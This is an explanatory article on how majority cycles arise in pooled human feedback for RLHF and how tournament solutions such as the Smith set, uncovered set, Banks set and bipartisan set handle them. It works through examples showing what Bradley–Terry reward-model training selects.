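# The Smith Set and Other Tournament Solutions for Cyclic Preferences in Human Feedback

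## How majority cycles arise in human feedback

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective choice. One of its oldest findings, Condorcet's paradox, is that majority preferences can form a cycle: most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would have preferred another. Tournament solutions are rules that handle such cycles by selecting a set of winners based on which option beats which in majority votes. If one option beats all the others, it is the only winner. A standard example is the Smith set, the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside the group.

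The same situation can arise when developers train AI language models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, the developer uses their comparisons to fit a reward model that gives each response a numerical score, and further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. The scores rank all responses from best to worst, but people's pooled comparisons may not fit any such ranking. When they don't, training resolves the conflict in a way that usually nobody has chosen.

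### From comparisons to majorities

The basic unit of the data is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. An annotator reads both and marks the better one, often on a scale. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, but the eight-point scale that some early projects used does not. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers who collected the eight-point answers still reduced them to a binary signal before training the reward model, which discarded the strength of the annotator's preference. Other projects ask annotators to rank several responses and then split the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six comparisons.

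The annotators for the most popular models are mostly paid professionals who work through data vendors. According to Lambert, a smaller contract costs around $500,000, and the data may arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. AI models now also supply part of the preference data. The labs have not published the proportions, but Lambert reports that they still treat the human data as a competitive advantage.

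When several annotators compare A with B, A beats B by *pairwise majority* if more than half prefer A. The *margin* is the number who prefer A minus the number who prefer B. If seven prefer A and three prefer B, the margin is four votes, or 0.4 as a share of the ten. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define the same quantities for a whole population, where P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B, and the margin is P(A ≻ B) − P(B ≻ A). The labels in a dataset are a sample from that population.

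Preference datasets usually have too few annotators per prompt to show what the majority prefers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its own dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones, HH and PRISM, which both have one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons, and for 2,582 prompts at least ten people judged the same set of responses. One of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has three to five annotators per pair of responses, while another has a single labeler for most comparisons. The population still has majority preferences when the data are too sparse to show them, and a reward model trained on scattered labels still combines the views of people who may disagree.

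### A cycle among consistent annotators

Take three annotators who each rank four responses to one prompt, best first:

- Annotator 1: A, B, C, D
- Annotator 2: B, C, D, A
- Annotator 3: C, D, A, B

Four responses make six pairs, and the votes come out as follows.

| Pair | Result | Annotators in the majority | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B, 2–1 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| B and C | B beats C, 2–1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
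| A and C | C beats A, 2–1 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| B and D | B beats D, 2–1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| A and D | D beats A, 2–1 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| C and D | C beats D, 3–0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |

These options form a *tournament*, which means that one option in every pair beats the other. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, points out that an odd number of annotators with strict rankings always produces a tournament, because no vote between two options can tie.

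A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option. None exists here, because A loses to C and D, B loses to A, C loses to B, and D loses to both B and C. These results contain *majority cycles*, which are chains of majority preferences that return to their start. In one cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A second runs through A, B and D, and a third through all four responses. Because of the third cycle, majorities would replace C with B, then B with A, and then A with D, even though all three annotators consider D worse than C.

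Each annotator's own ranking has no cycle. The cycle appears in the majority preferences because a different pair of annotators makes up the majority in each comparison: annotators 1 and 3 put A above B, annotators 1 and 2 put B above C, and annotators 2 and 3 put C above A.

McGarvey proved in 1953 that voters with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of pairwise majorities. Brandt and colleagues give the construction, which adds two voters for each pair in which X should beat Y. One ranks X first, Y second and the remaining options below in some order. The other ranks the remaining options first, in the reverse of that order, followed by X and then Y. The two voters agree that X is better than Y and cancel each other out on every other pair, so all the voters together produce exactly the desired majorities. With m options this takes at most m(m − 1) voters, so twelve are enough for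 any pattern on four responses. Later work reduced the number needed to the order of m/log m. Screening out annotators who contradict themselves therefore does not prevent cycles.

However, the format of the feedback can hide a cycle. In Community Alignment, annotators see four responses and pick their favourite. If the three annotators above did that, they would pick A, B and C. The data would show one vote each way between A and B, since annotator 3 chose neither, and the same tie between B and C and between A and C. D would appear to lose to A by one vote to none, although two of the three annotators prefer D to A. To see the cycle, an analyst needs the full rankings or a separate vote on each pair.

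### Scores and cycles

A reward model gives each response y a number r(y). In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that r(X) > r(Y) whenever X beats Y by majority. They don't restrict the size of the gap or the formula that connects scores to votes. They prove that when no pair is tied, a score that meets this condition exists if and only if there is no majority cycle.

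One direction is easy to show. In the example, a score that agreed with the majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible because r(A) can't be greater than itself.

For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. In any tournament, we can arrange the responses in a line so that each beats the next. We start with one response and add the others one at a time, placing each directly in front of the first response in the line that it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Every response ahead of the new one then beats it. Now consider any two responses in the finished line. If the later one beat the earlier one, that win and the wins along the line between them would form a cycle. There are no cycles, so the earlier one wins. Scores that decrease from the front of the line to the back therefore agree with every majority.

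In the example, the procedure can produce the order A, B, C, D. Each response beats the next, but C and D both beat A, so scores that decrease in this order contradict two majorities. Every order contradicts at least one majority, and the order B, C, D, A contradicts only A's win over B.

Liu and colleagues also show that any cycle, however long, contains a cycle of three. Take the shortest cycle in the tournament and suppose it has more than three members, with X first, Y second and Z last, so that X beats Y and Z beats X. If Z beat Y, skipping X would give a shorter cycle, which is a contradiction. So Y beats Z, and X, Y and Z form a cycle of three. In the example's long cycle (A, B, C, D and back to A), B beats D, so A, B and D form a cycle of three. Checking the responses three at a time is therefore enough to tell whether a score can agree with all the majorities. This shortcut assumes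 there are no ties. If A and C tie and B and D tie, the four responses can form a cycle with no cycle of three inside it.

Developers normally fit a *Bradley–Terry model*, which is much more restrictive than the theorem requires. In this model, the probability that an annotator prefers X to Y is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(X) − r(Y) is the difference between the scores of X and Y. The impossibility applies here too, because a Bradley–Terry score is one kind of score. Even without cycles, the model may not match the actual vote shares, because it forces the log-odds of X over Z to equal the log-odds of X over Y plus the log-odds of Y over Z.

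When majority preferences form a cycle, the fitting procedure still returns a score, with no visible sign of failure. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, this score ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share of annotators who prefer a response to a randomly drawn rival. Liu and colleagues take their theorem as a reason to model pairwise preferences directly, without a score. That inference depends on the premise that a score ought to agree with every majority. Someone who cares about average support across all comparisons may accept overruling a narrow majority, and in a cycle any single choice of response overrules at least one majority. A lottery over several responses can avoid breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point.

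### RLHF as preference aggregation

The best-known case for treating human feedback as a voting problem is *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a position paper by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) that came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. It argues that RLHF developers were already aggregating preferences, whether or not they thought of it that way. Standard RLHF assumes that one true reward function underlies everyone's comparisons and treats disagreement as noise. If annotators in fact want different things, fitting that function combines their preferences by an unstated rule, which the paper describes as "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

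The paper proposes making the rule explicit. In one version, a jury of annotators ranks the responses to each prompt, a voting rule merges the rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In another, a model learns to predict how individual evaluators would rate a response, and a simulated population representing the people affected then makes the decision. The paper acknowledges that feedback from more varied people may be less consistent, and illustrates this with a three-voter cycle, but argues that social choice theory exists to produce consistent decisions from such input.

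The theory does not supply one correct rule, though. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, concerns methods that turn any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking of three or more options. If the method respects unanimous preferences and lets the collective order of X and Y depend only on how individuals order X and Y, then one individual dictates the result. To avoid dictatorship and its near relatives, as Conitzer and colleagues put the general lesson, the verdict on X and Y has to depend partly on other options. There are many ways to arrange that, and they disagree. The paper's example has 23 voters and three options:

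| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, with margins of 1, 3 and 7.

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. C has six first places, A has eight and B has nine, so C is removed first. Four of its ballots move to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11. In a three-way cycle like this one, ranked pairs discards the majority with the smallest margin, which here is A's win over B. That leaves B over C and C over A, so B wins.

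So the same 23 ballots elect C, A or B, depending on the rule. Each rule uses more than the list of which option beats which. A tournament solution uses only that list, so it has to return all three options, since each beats one rival and loses to the other. Conitzer and colleagues do not discuss this or the Smith set, and the phrase "tournament solutions" appears in their paper only in the title of a 1996 work that they cite on near-identical options.

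In a more recent position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. They want researchers to establish whether annotations are preferences at all before debating which rule should combine them. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The figure does not measure how many cycles are spurious, because those verdicts did not compare two responses. Still, a single changed ranking can flip a close contest. If one of the four voters who rank A, B, C had put B first and A second, B would have beaten A by 12 to 11 and become the Condorcet winner. Among the three annotators, B would beat all the other responses if annotator 3 merely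 swapped A and B, the bottom two in that ranking.

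## The Smith set, the Schwartz set and the uncovered set

When majorities cycle, no single option beats all the others. The *Smith set*, or top cycle, is the smallest nonempty group of options whose members each beat every option outside it. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat a fourth option, the Smith set is {A, B, C}.

*A note on condorcet sets* (Good, 1971) gave this definition for voters choosing between political platforms. It grew out of an informal suggestion by C. J. Goetz, who asked only that every member of the group beat every option outside it. More than one group can meet that condition. If P beats Q and R, and Q beats R, then {P} and {P, Q} both do. Good tried also requiring each member to lose to some other member, and then to beat some other member as well, but found examples where several groups still qualified. Requiring the smallest group left only one.

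The Smith set is named after the mathematician John H. Smith. His 1973 paper *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* is mainly about which methods of combining rankings work for electorates of any size, and in particular which ones guarantee that if two bodies of voters each prefer A to B, the combined body does too. Smith found that these were point systems, such as the Borda count. The paper also introduced the condition that if every option in a group beats every option outside it, the collective ranking should put the whole group on top. In 1977 Peter Fishburn applied this condition to the smallest such group and called it Smith's Condorcet principle.

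### Finding the Smith set

Call a group *dominant* if each member beats every option outside it. The set of all options is trivially dominant, so at least one dominant group exists. Of any two dominant groups, one must contain the other. Otherwise the first would have a member X that is not in the second, and the second a member Y that is not in the first, so X would beat Y and Y would beat X. The dominant groups therefore sit inside one another like nested boxes, and with finitely many options there is a unique smallest one. (Good's own existence proof removes, one at a time, options that beat nothing among those that remain. It gets stuck when one three-way cycle sits above another, as in an example from the same note, because every option then beats something.)

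In a tournament, the Smith set is also the set of options that can reach every other option by a chain of wins. An option outside the set beats only other outsiders, so no chain of wins leads from it into the set. If a member X couldn't reach some options, those options would beat X and everything X reaches, since otherwise X could reach them too. They would then form a dominant group without X, which is impossible because every dominant group contains the whole Smith set.

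The procedure for computing the Smith set starts with an option that has the most wins, then repeatedly adds every option that beats or ties a member until there is nothing to add. The first option must belong to the Smith set because, if k options are outside it, each member has at least k wins, while an outsider can beat at most the k − 1 other outsiders. Every added option must also belong, because members of the Smith set beat every outsider. When the procedure stops, the options it has collected beat all the others. Brandt and colleagues note that the running time grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

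In the example with three annotators, A beats B, B beats C and D, C beats A and D, and D beats A. B and C have two wins each, and A and D have one each. Starting from B, the procedure adds A, which beats B. It then adds C and D, which both beat A, so the Smith set contains all four responses.

### A response that everyone ranks below another

The main objection to the Smith set is that it includes D even though all three annotators prefer C to D. D is a member because it beats A, A beats B, and B beats C. Good observed that majority preference, unlike unanimous preference, is not transitive, which is why a chain of majorities can lead from D to a response that everyone likes better.

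The objection also affects training methods. A method is *Smith-consistent* if it gives positive probability only to members of the Smith set, so such a method could produce D every time.

Deleting unanimously rejected responses before applying the rule is a fragile fix. If each of the three annotators is replaced by a thousand people with the same ranking, and one person in the first thousand swaps C and D, then C beats D by 2,999 votes to 1. D is no longer unanimously rejected, but the majority preferences are unchanged, so D is still in the Smith set.

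One defense of the Smith set is that it is a minimum standard, which rules out options that lose to every member of a better group without recommending everything that remains. That is fair, but the standard can exclude nothing, as in the example. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2020), in *Margin of Victory in Tournaments*, cite a proof that when there are many options and the result of each pair is random, the Smith set is likely to include every option. Real majorities are not random, so this result is more a warning about how little the rule can exclude than a forecast.

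### Ties and the Schwartz set

Suppose one annotator ranks three responses C, A, B and another ranks them A, B, C. Both prefer A to B, and C ties with each of the others. The Smith set is {A, B, C}, which includes B even though both annotators prefer A to B. The set {A} is not dominant because A only ties with C, and {A, C} is not dominant because C only ties with B.

Thomas Schwartz proposed a stricter set in 1970. The *Schwartz set* combines every group that no outside option beats and that contains no smaller group of the same kind. In the example, nothing beats A or C, so {A} and {C} both qualify. B is excluded because A beats it, so the Schwartz set is {A, C}. It always lies inside the Smith set. Without ties the two are the same, because the members of a group that no outsider beats must then beat every outsider.

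Which set is more sensible depends on what a tie means. If C and B tie because people are evenly split, nothing offsets B's loss to A, and it is reasonable to leave B out. But a tie can also stand for a comparison that nobody has made, and preference datasets have many of these. Brandt and colleagues show that an option belongs to the Smith set exactly when some way of breaking the ties would put it there. If later votes showed that B beats C and C beats A, the three responses would form a cycle and B would belong in the set. The Smith set is therefore the cautious choice when data is missing.

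Removing a loser can also add a new winner to the Schwartz set, a defect that the Smith set avoids. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A and C tie. The Schwartz set is {A}, with C excluded because B beats it. If B is removed, the Schwartz set becomes {A, C}.

### Covering

X *covers* Y when X beats Y and also beats everything that Y beats. The *uncovered set* contains the options that no other option covers. Fishburn proposed it in 1977, and Nicholas Miller proposed it independently in 1980. In the example, D beats only A, and C beats both A and D, so C covers D. This is the only case of covering, so the uncovered set is {A, B, C}.

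Equivalently, an option is uncovered if and only if it can reach every other option in at most two wins, meaning that it either beats the other option or beats something that does. Suppose Y beats X but does not cover it. Then X beats some Z that Y fails to beat, so Z beats Y, and X reaches Y through Z. For example, A loses to C and D but beats B, which beats them both. D loses to C and can reach it only in three wins, through A and B.

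The uncovered set excludes any response that everyone ranks below another. If everyone prefers C to D, then anyone who prefers D to some third response also prefers C to it, so C beats whatever D beats and therefore covers D. This assumes that each annotator has a consistent ranking, and it can fail if annotators vote on each pair separately and contradict themselves. In the version with 3,000 people, C still covers D, because covering depends only on the majorities. Brandt and Geist proved in 2014 that a tournament solution excludes every unanimously rejected option, whatever the rankings, only if its winners always lie inside the uncovered set.

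An option with the highest *Copeland score*, meaning the most pairwise wins, is always uncovered. If X covers Y, X has all of Y's wins plus the win over Y itself, so X's score is at least one higher and Y cannot be a top scorer. The uncovered set is therefore never empty. It also lies inside the Smith set, because each member of the Smith set beats every outsider, including any that another outsider beats, and so covers them all.

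Which responses have the highest Copeland score can depend on how many similar responses are included. In the example, B and C have the highest score. Without D, A, B and C have one win each, so all three tie. Adding D, which everyone ranks below C, gives B and C an extra win each and pushes A out. C and D have the same results against A and B, so B in effect gets credit twice for beating one kind of response. A language model can easily produce several near-identical responses to a prompt, and the Copeland score then depends on how many of each kind the developer happened to sample. The uncovered set is {A, B, C} with or without D.

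### Narrower sets

Several rules select from within the uncovered set, including the *Banks set*, which Jeffrey Banks introduced in 1985. Brandt (2008), in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, treats the Banks set and the uncovered set in one framework. X is uncovered if no option beats every member of the group made up of X and everything X beats. X is in the Banks set if there is a group without cycles, in which X beats every other member, such that no option beats the whole group. This second group contains only X and options that X beats, so an option that beat everyone in the first group would also beat everyone in the second. Every Banks winner is therefore uncovered. In the example, A qualifies through {A, B}, B through {B, C, D}, and C through {A, C, D}. D fails because it beats only A, and C beats both D and A.

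The Banks set also describes the possible outcomes of a voting procedure. A committee votes on two options, puts the winner up against a third, and so on, and its members look ahead and vote strategically. Brandt and colleagues report that the options that can win under some order of voting are exactly the Banks set. If the committee instead considers the options in sequence and accepts or rejects each one outright, the possible winners are exactly the Smith set.

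The *bipartisan set* is defined through a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option beats the other's wins a point. Every tournament has exactly one optimal way to randomise, and the bipartisan set contains the options that have positive probability under this optimal strategy. In the example, those options are A, B and C, with probability one third each. D beats A but loses to B and C, so naming D against this strategy loses on average. The payoffs depend only on which option wins, so a lottery that also uses the margins can give different probabilities.

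Schwartz's *tournament equilibrium set*, from 1990, discounts defeats by weak opponents. *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* (Dickey and Terzoglou, 2026) explains it through "serious challengers". The serious challengers of X are the options the rule selects when it is applied only to the options that beat X. This definition refers to itself, but the process ends because each step involves fewer options. The rule then selects everything in the smallest groups that contain the serious challengers of all their members. C and D both beat A, but C beats D, so only C is a serious challenger of A. B's only challenger is A, and C's only challenger is B, so A, B and C form such a group. D is not a serious challenger of any response, so the rule does not select it, even though it beats A.

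| Rule | Winners in the example | Always excludes unanimously rejected options | Unaffected by removing losers | Cost of testing one option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith set | A, B, C, D | No | Yes | Linear |
| Uncovered set | A, B, C | Yes | No | Polynomial |
| Copeland winners | B, C | Yes | No | Linear |
| Banks set | A, B, C | Yes | No | NP-complete |
| Bipartisan set | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Polynomial |
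| Tournament equilibrium set | A, B, C | Yes | No | PSPACE-complete |

The tournament equilibrium set lies inside the Banks set, which lies inside the uncovered set, which lies inside the Smith set. The bipartisan set and the Copeland winners also lie inside the uncovered set. For decades nobody knew whether the Banks set and the bipartisan set always share an option. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (Brandt and Grundbacher, 2023) showed that they don't, using a tournament of 36 options in which 27 are in the Banks set and the other nine are in the bipartisan set. The tournament equilibrium set can therefore also be disjoint from the bipartisan set. This means that two methods of narrowing the uncovered set can select entirely different responses.

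### The cost of computing the winners

The uncovered set can be computed with a few matrix operations, and the bipartisan set with a linear program. Deciding whether an option belongs to the Banks set is NP-complete, even when the majorities come from only five voters, so an algorithm that is always fast exists only if P = NP. But a simple procedure quickly finds one member of the Banks set. It goes through the options in any order and keeps each one that beats everything kept so far. The last one kept is a member. In the order A, D, B, C, the procedure keeps A, then D, skips B because A beats it, and keeps C, so C is in the Banks set.

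Researchers had known since 2008 that testing whether an option belongs to the tournament equilibrium set is NP-hard. In 2026 Dickey and Terzoglou proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. They translate logical formulas of the form "for every x there is a y such that ..." into tournaments, so that the recursion in the rule's definition works through the formula one quantifier at a time. In these tournaments, finding some winner takes only quadratic time, but deciding whether a particular option is a winner is hard. It is still unknown whether there is a fast way to find a winner in every tournament.

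This would matter for a method that applied these rules to thousands of candidate responses, but it doesn't matter for four, where we can work out every set by hand.

### What narrowing gives up

The Smith set can be defined in one sentence, while the tournament equilibrium set needs a recursive definition. Narrower rules can also lose *stability*, which roughly means that adding or removing losing options never changes the winners. The uncovered set is not stable in this sense. Suppose the majorities among A, B, C and D stay the same, but C's win over D is no longer unanimous, and a new response E beats C and loses to A, B and D. B covers E, so E is not a winner. But C no longer covers D, because D beats E and E beats C, so D enters the uncovered set. If the developer drops E, D leaves the set again, so whether D counts as a good response depends on whether the sample included a bad one.

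The bipartisan set is stable and still excludes D in both cases. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* that no stable tournament solution narrows it further. They also give a tournament of 24 options in which the tournament equilibrium set is not stable. That set is always stable for up to 14 options, so this failure would not occur with the handful of responses that annotators usually see. The bipartisan set looks like the best of the narrow rules on these criteria.

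Resistance to strategic voting is harder to keep. Suppose annotators know that someone will choose from the winning set using a fixed order of priority, but don't know the order. Under the Smith set, an annotator can never be sure that a false ranking which might help them won't hurt them instead. Brandt and colleagues report a computer-aided proof that no tournament solution has this protection if it always excludes unanimously rejected options. Fixing the problem with D therefore means giving up this protection, which matters at least where annotators care about the outcome and know the rule. Paid annotators may have little reason to game it, but an organised group giving feedback on a political topic might.

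Even the narrowest of these sets may contain several responses, and a model has to output one. In a three-way cycle, like the one among the 23 voters, every tournament solution returns all three options. Brill and colleagues study a way to rank the members of a set by counting how many pairwise results would have to change before each member dropped out. In the example, all three options tie, because changing one result is enough to remove any of them from the uncovered set. Reversing A's win over B makes B a Condorcet winner and removes A and C, and reversing B's win over C makes C a Condorcet winner and removes B. To choose among the three, a developer has to use something other than the list of wins, such as the margins, a tie-breaking rule or a random draw.

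## What reward-model training selects, and how common cycles are

Standard reward-model training uses the size of each majority as well as its direction. Under idealised conditions, it ranks responses by Borda score, which measures average support against random rivals. In the example with three annotators, a response earns three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. C gets 6 points, B gets 5, A gets 4 and D gets 3, so C ranks first even though two of the three annotators prefer B to C.

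### Why the score follows the Borda count

Training adjusts the scores to minimize a *loss*, a measure of how badly they fit the data. When an annotator prefers y to z, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The loss is small when the preferred response has a much higher score.

Halpern and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which the true vote share for every pair is known, the responses in each pair are random draws, and each response can take any score. If r(y) rises slightly, the average loss changes in proportion to the average of

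σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)

over random rivals z. At the minimum this average is zero, so the average win rate that the model predicts for y equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The average of σ(t − r(z)) increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

This condition constrains only the averages. In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for C, 0.17 for B, −0.17 for A and −0.53 for D. These scores give the following predictions for C.

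| Rival | Annotators who prefer C | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 67% |
| B | 33% | 59% |
| D | 100% | 74% |
| Average | 67% | 67% |

The average is right, but the model predicts the wrong winner between B and C because C's unanimous win over D makes up for its loss to B.

Because the rivals are random draws, the ranking depends on which responses the developer samples. Suppose there are four near-identical versions of B instead of one, and annotators split evenly between any two of them. A then comes first because it does well against B. It scores 10 points, while each version of B scores 9.5 and C scores 9. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the related point that when majority preferences form a cycle, the fitted reward depends on which comparisons are in the dataset.

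The reinforcement learning step then turns scores into probabilities. In the standard formulation, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one. The ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the four responses start out equally likely, C gets 39% of the probability at β = 1 and 97% at β = 10. With finite β and finite scores, no response's probability falls to exactly zero, so this training is not strictly Smith-consistent unless the Smith set contains every response. In practice, it matters more which response gains the most.

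### A top score outside the Smith set

The response with the highest Borda score can lie outside the Smith set. Suppose two annotators rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, and three other annotators rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each rival by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Smith set. But X has the highest Borda score, with 7 points to Z's 6 and Y's 2.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same five rankings, with colours as the options, in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. In controlled experiments, they found that standard RLHF returned the colour with the highest Borda score instead of the majority's favourite. They also point out that this result depends on Y, an option that should be irrelevant. All five annotators rank Y below X, yet Z wins by 3 to 2 if Y is removed.

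One argument for choosing X is that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five annotators rank Z last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, and mention the classic complaint that this rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. A Condorcet winner's Borda score is always above average, because it has more than half the votes against every rival. Still, a developer who wants the model to follow majorities can't rely on this loss.

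### Training on majority labels

Developers can bring the top response back into the Smith set by replacing the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice before training. Every vote share then becomes 0 or 1, and the average win rate becomes the share of rivals that a response beats. By the same derivation, the reward model now ranks responses by Copeland score, so the top response is uncovered and therefore in the Smith set. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already reduce votes to majority labels because they treat the disagreement as noise.

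When the Smith set excludes some responses, no finite scores minimise the loss. Members of the set win every labelled comparison against outsiders, so widening the gap between members' and outsiders' scores always reduces the loss. Adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores makes the best scores finite and still ranks responses by their number of wins. Without the penalty, the gap keeps growing as training continues, which pushes the probability of outsiders towards zero.

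Majority labels discard the margins, though. In the cycle among 23 voters, the majorities of 12 to 11 and 15 to 8 count equally. Each of the three options has one win, so they all get the same score and the trained model keeps its initial probabilities. In the example with three annotators, B and C tie for first.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use the Copeland result to explain why RLHF works well despite failing several standard tests from social choice theory. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt, since a second label would double the cost, so every vote share is 0 or 1. They prove that ordinary training then ranks the Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduces the whole majority order if there are no cycles. For data with several annotators per pair, they recommend taking the majority vote on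 each pair before training, a method they call Copeland RLHF. They consider the good behaviour of ordinary RLHF "largely incidental" because it results from tight budgets.

However, if only one annotator labels each pair, the label may not match the population's majority preference. Suppose 40% of a large population rank the responses X, Y, Z and 60% rank them Z, X, Y, and a different randomly chosen person labels each pair. Z wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. X wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%, because everyone prefers it to Y. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. The theorem guarantees that training finds the Condorcet winner of the labels, but here that winner is more often X than Z, the population's Condorcet winner.

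The assumption is also less realistic than it looks. Xiao and colleagues base it partly on a 2022 OpenAI project in which each labeler ranked four to nine responses. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels contain no cycle, and the best fit is that person's ranking. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts. If it can't memorize each label, it will probably predict something closer to the vote shares, which moves its ranking closer to the Borda ranking.

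### Missing comparisons and limited reward models

Both the Borda and the Copeland results assume that the data include every pair equally often. If the five annotators compare Z with X and Z with Y, but never X with Y, the Bradley–Terry model can match both votes exactly, and it ranks Z first. If they also compare X with Y equally often, X moves ahead of Z, although nobody's opinion of Z has changed.

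Majority labels have a similar weakness. If Z wins its only comparison, and X wins five but never meets Z, a penalised fit can give X the higher score. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) criticises social choice analyses of alignment, including the one by Xiao and colleagues, for neglecting how developers sample the pairs.

The results also require a reward model that can give each response any score. If the score can only be length multiplied by a constant, the longest or the shortest response always comes first, so a medium-length Condorcet winner cannot, whichever labels the developer uses. Real reward models are far more flexible, but they still have to give similar scores to responses they represent similarly. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ge and co-authors showing that rewards linear in their parameters can even rank a response above one that everyone prefers to it.

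### How often cycles should occur in theory

Liu and colleagues estimated how often cycles occur among three responses. They found that about 6% of randomly chosen mixes of the six possible rankings in a population produce a cycle. This estimate treats every mix as equally likely, and there is no reason to expect that of real populations.

A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three annotators each rank n responses completely at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The case of three annotators shows why this probability approaches one. With three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle, or one in 18. If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that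 no group has a cycle is (17/18) to the power of the number of groups. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 43% with 30 responses and over 99% with 300.

They extend the theorem to the *Luce model*, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one from those left with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of a cycle still approaches one as the number of responses grows, although the constants now depend on the bounds and on the number of annotators.

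An important limit of the theorem is that the number of annotators stays fixed. Under the Luce model, an annotator ranks y above z with the Bradley–Terry probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(z)), where λ is a response's weight. If the weights are all different, the majority in an unlimited population always prefers the response with the higher weight, so its preferences never cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a small panel. In Liu and colleagues' model, a reward score therefore represents the population perfectly, although they conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences.

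A cycle also matters less if it doesn't involve the best responses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all, so the Smith set contains only the fourth. They therefore also study how often a Condorcet winner exists. With three annotators and bounded Luce weights, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This result also assumes a fixed panel size.

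Real preferences may have structure that prevents cycles, such as *single-peakedness*, where the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite point. If annotators disagreed only about the ideal length of an answer, their majority preferences would not form cycles. Cycles can arise only when the disagreement doesn't fit on one line, which is more likely when annotators weigh accuracy, tone and caution differently.

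### Measured cycles

Data that could test these predictions for human judgments of AI responses are scarce. A useful dataset would have several people judge every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. Community Alignment doesn't qualify, because its annotators only pick a favourite. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) noted the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built a "cyclic preference dataset" by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness from one comparison to the next. This tests whether a model can learn cycles but doesn't measure how often people produce them. Research on voters has had a similar problem. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet’s Paradox*, describe earlier empirical studies as often limited by unsatisfactory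 data.

The closest human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. In the selection of Arena votes used in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other model, but the results did not fit a total order. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that methods that allow for cyclic win rates predict new Arena votes almost no better than methods that don't, so any cycles among those models are probably weak. But these results compare models across many prompts, and averaging could hide cycles among the responses to a single prompt.

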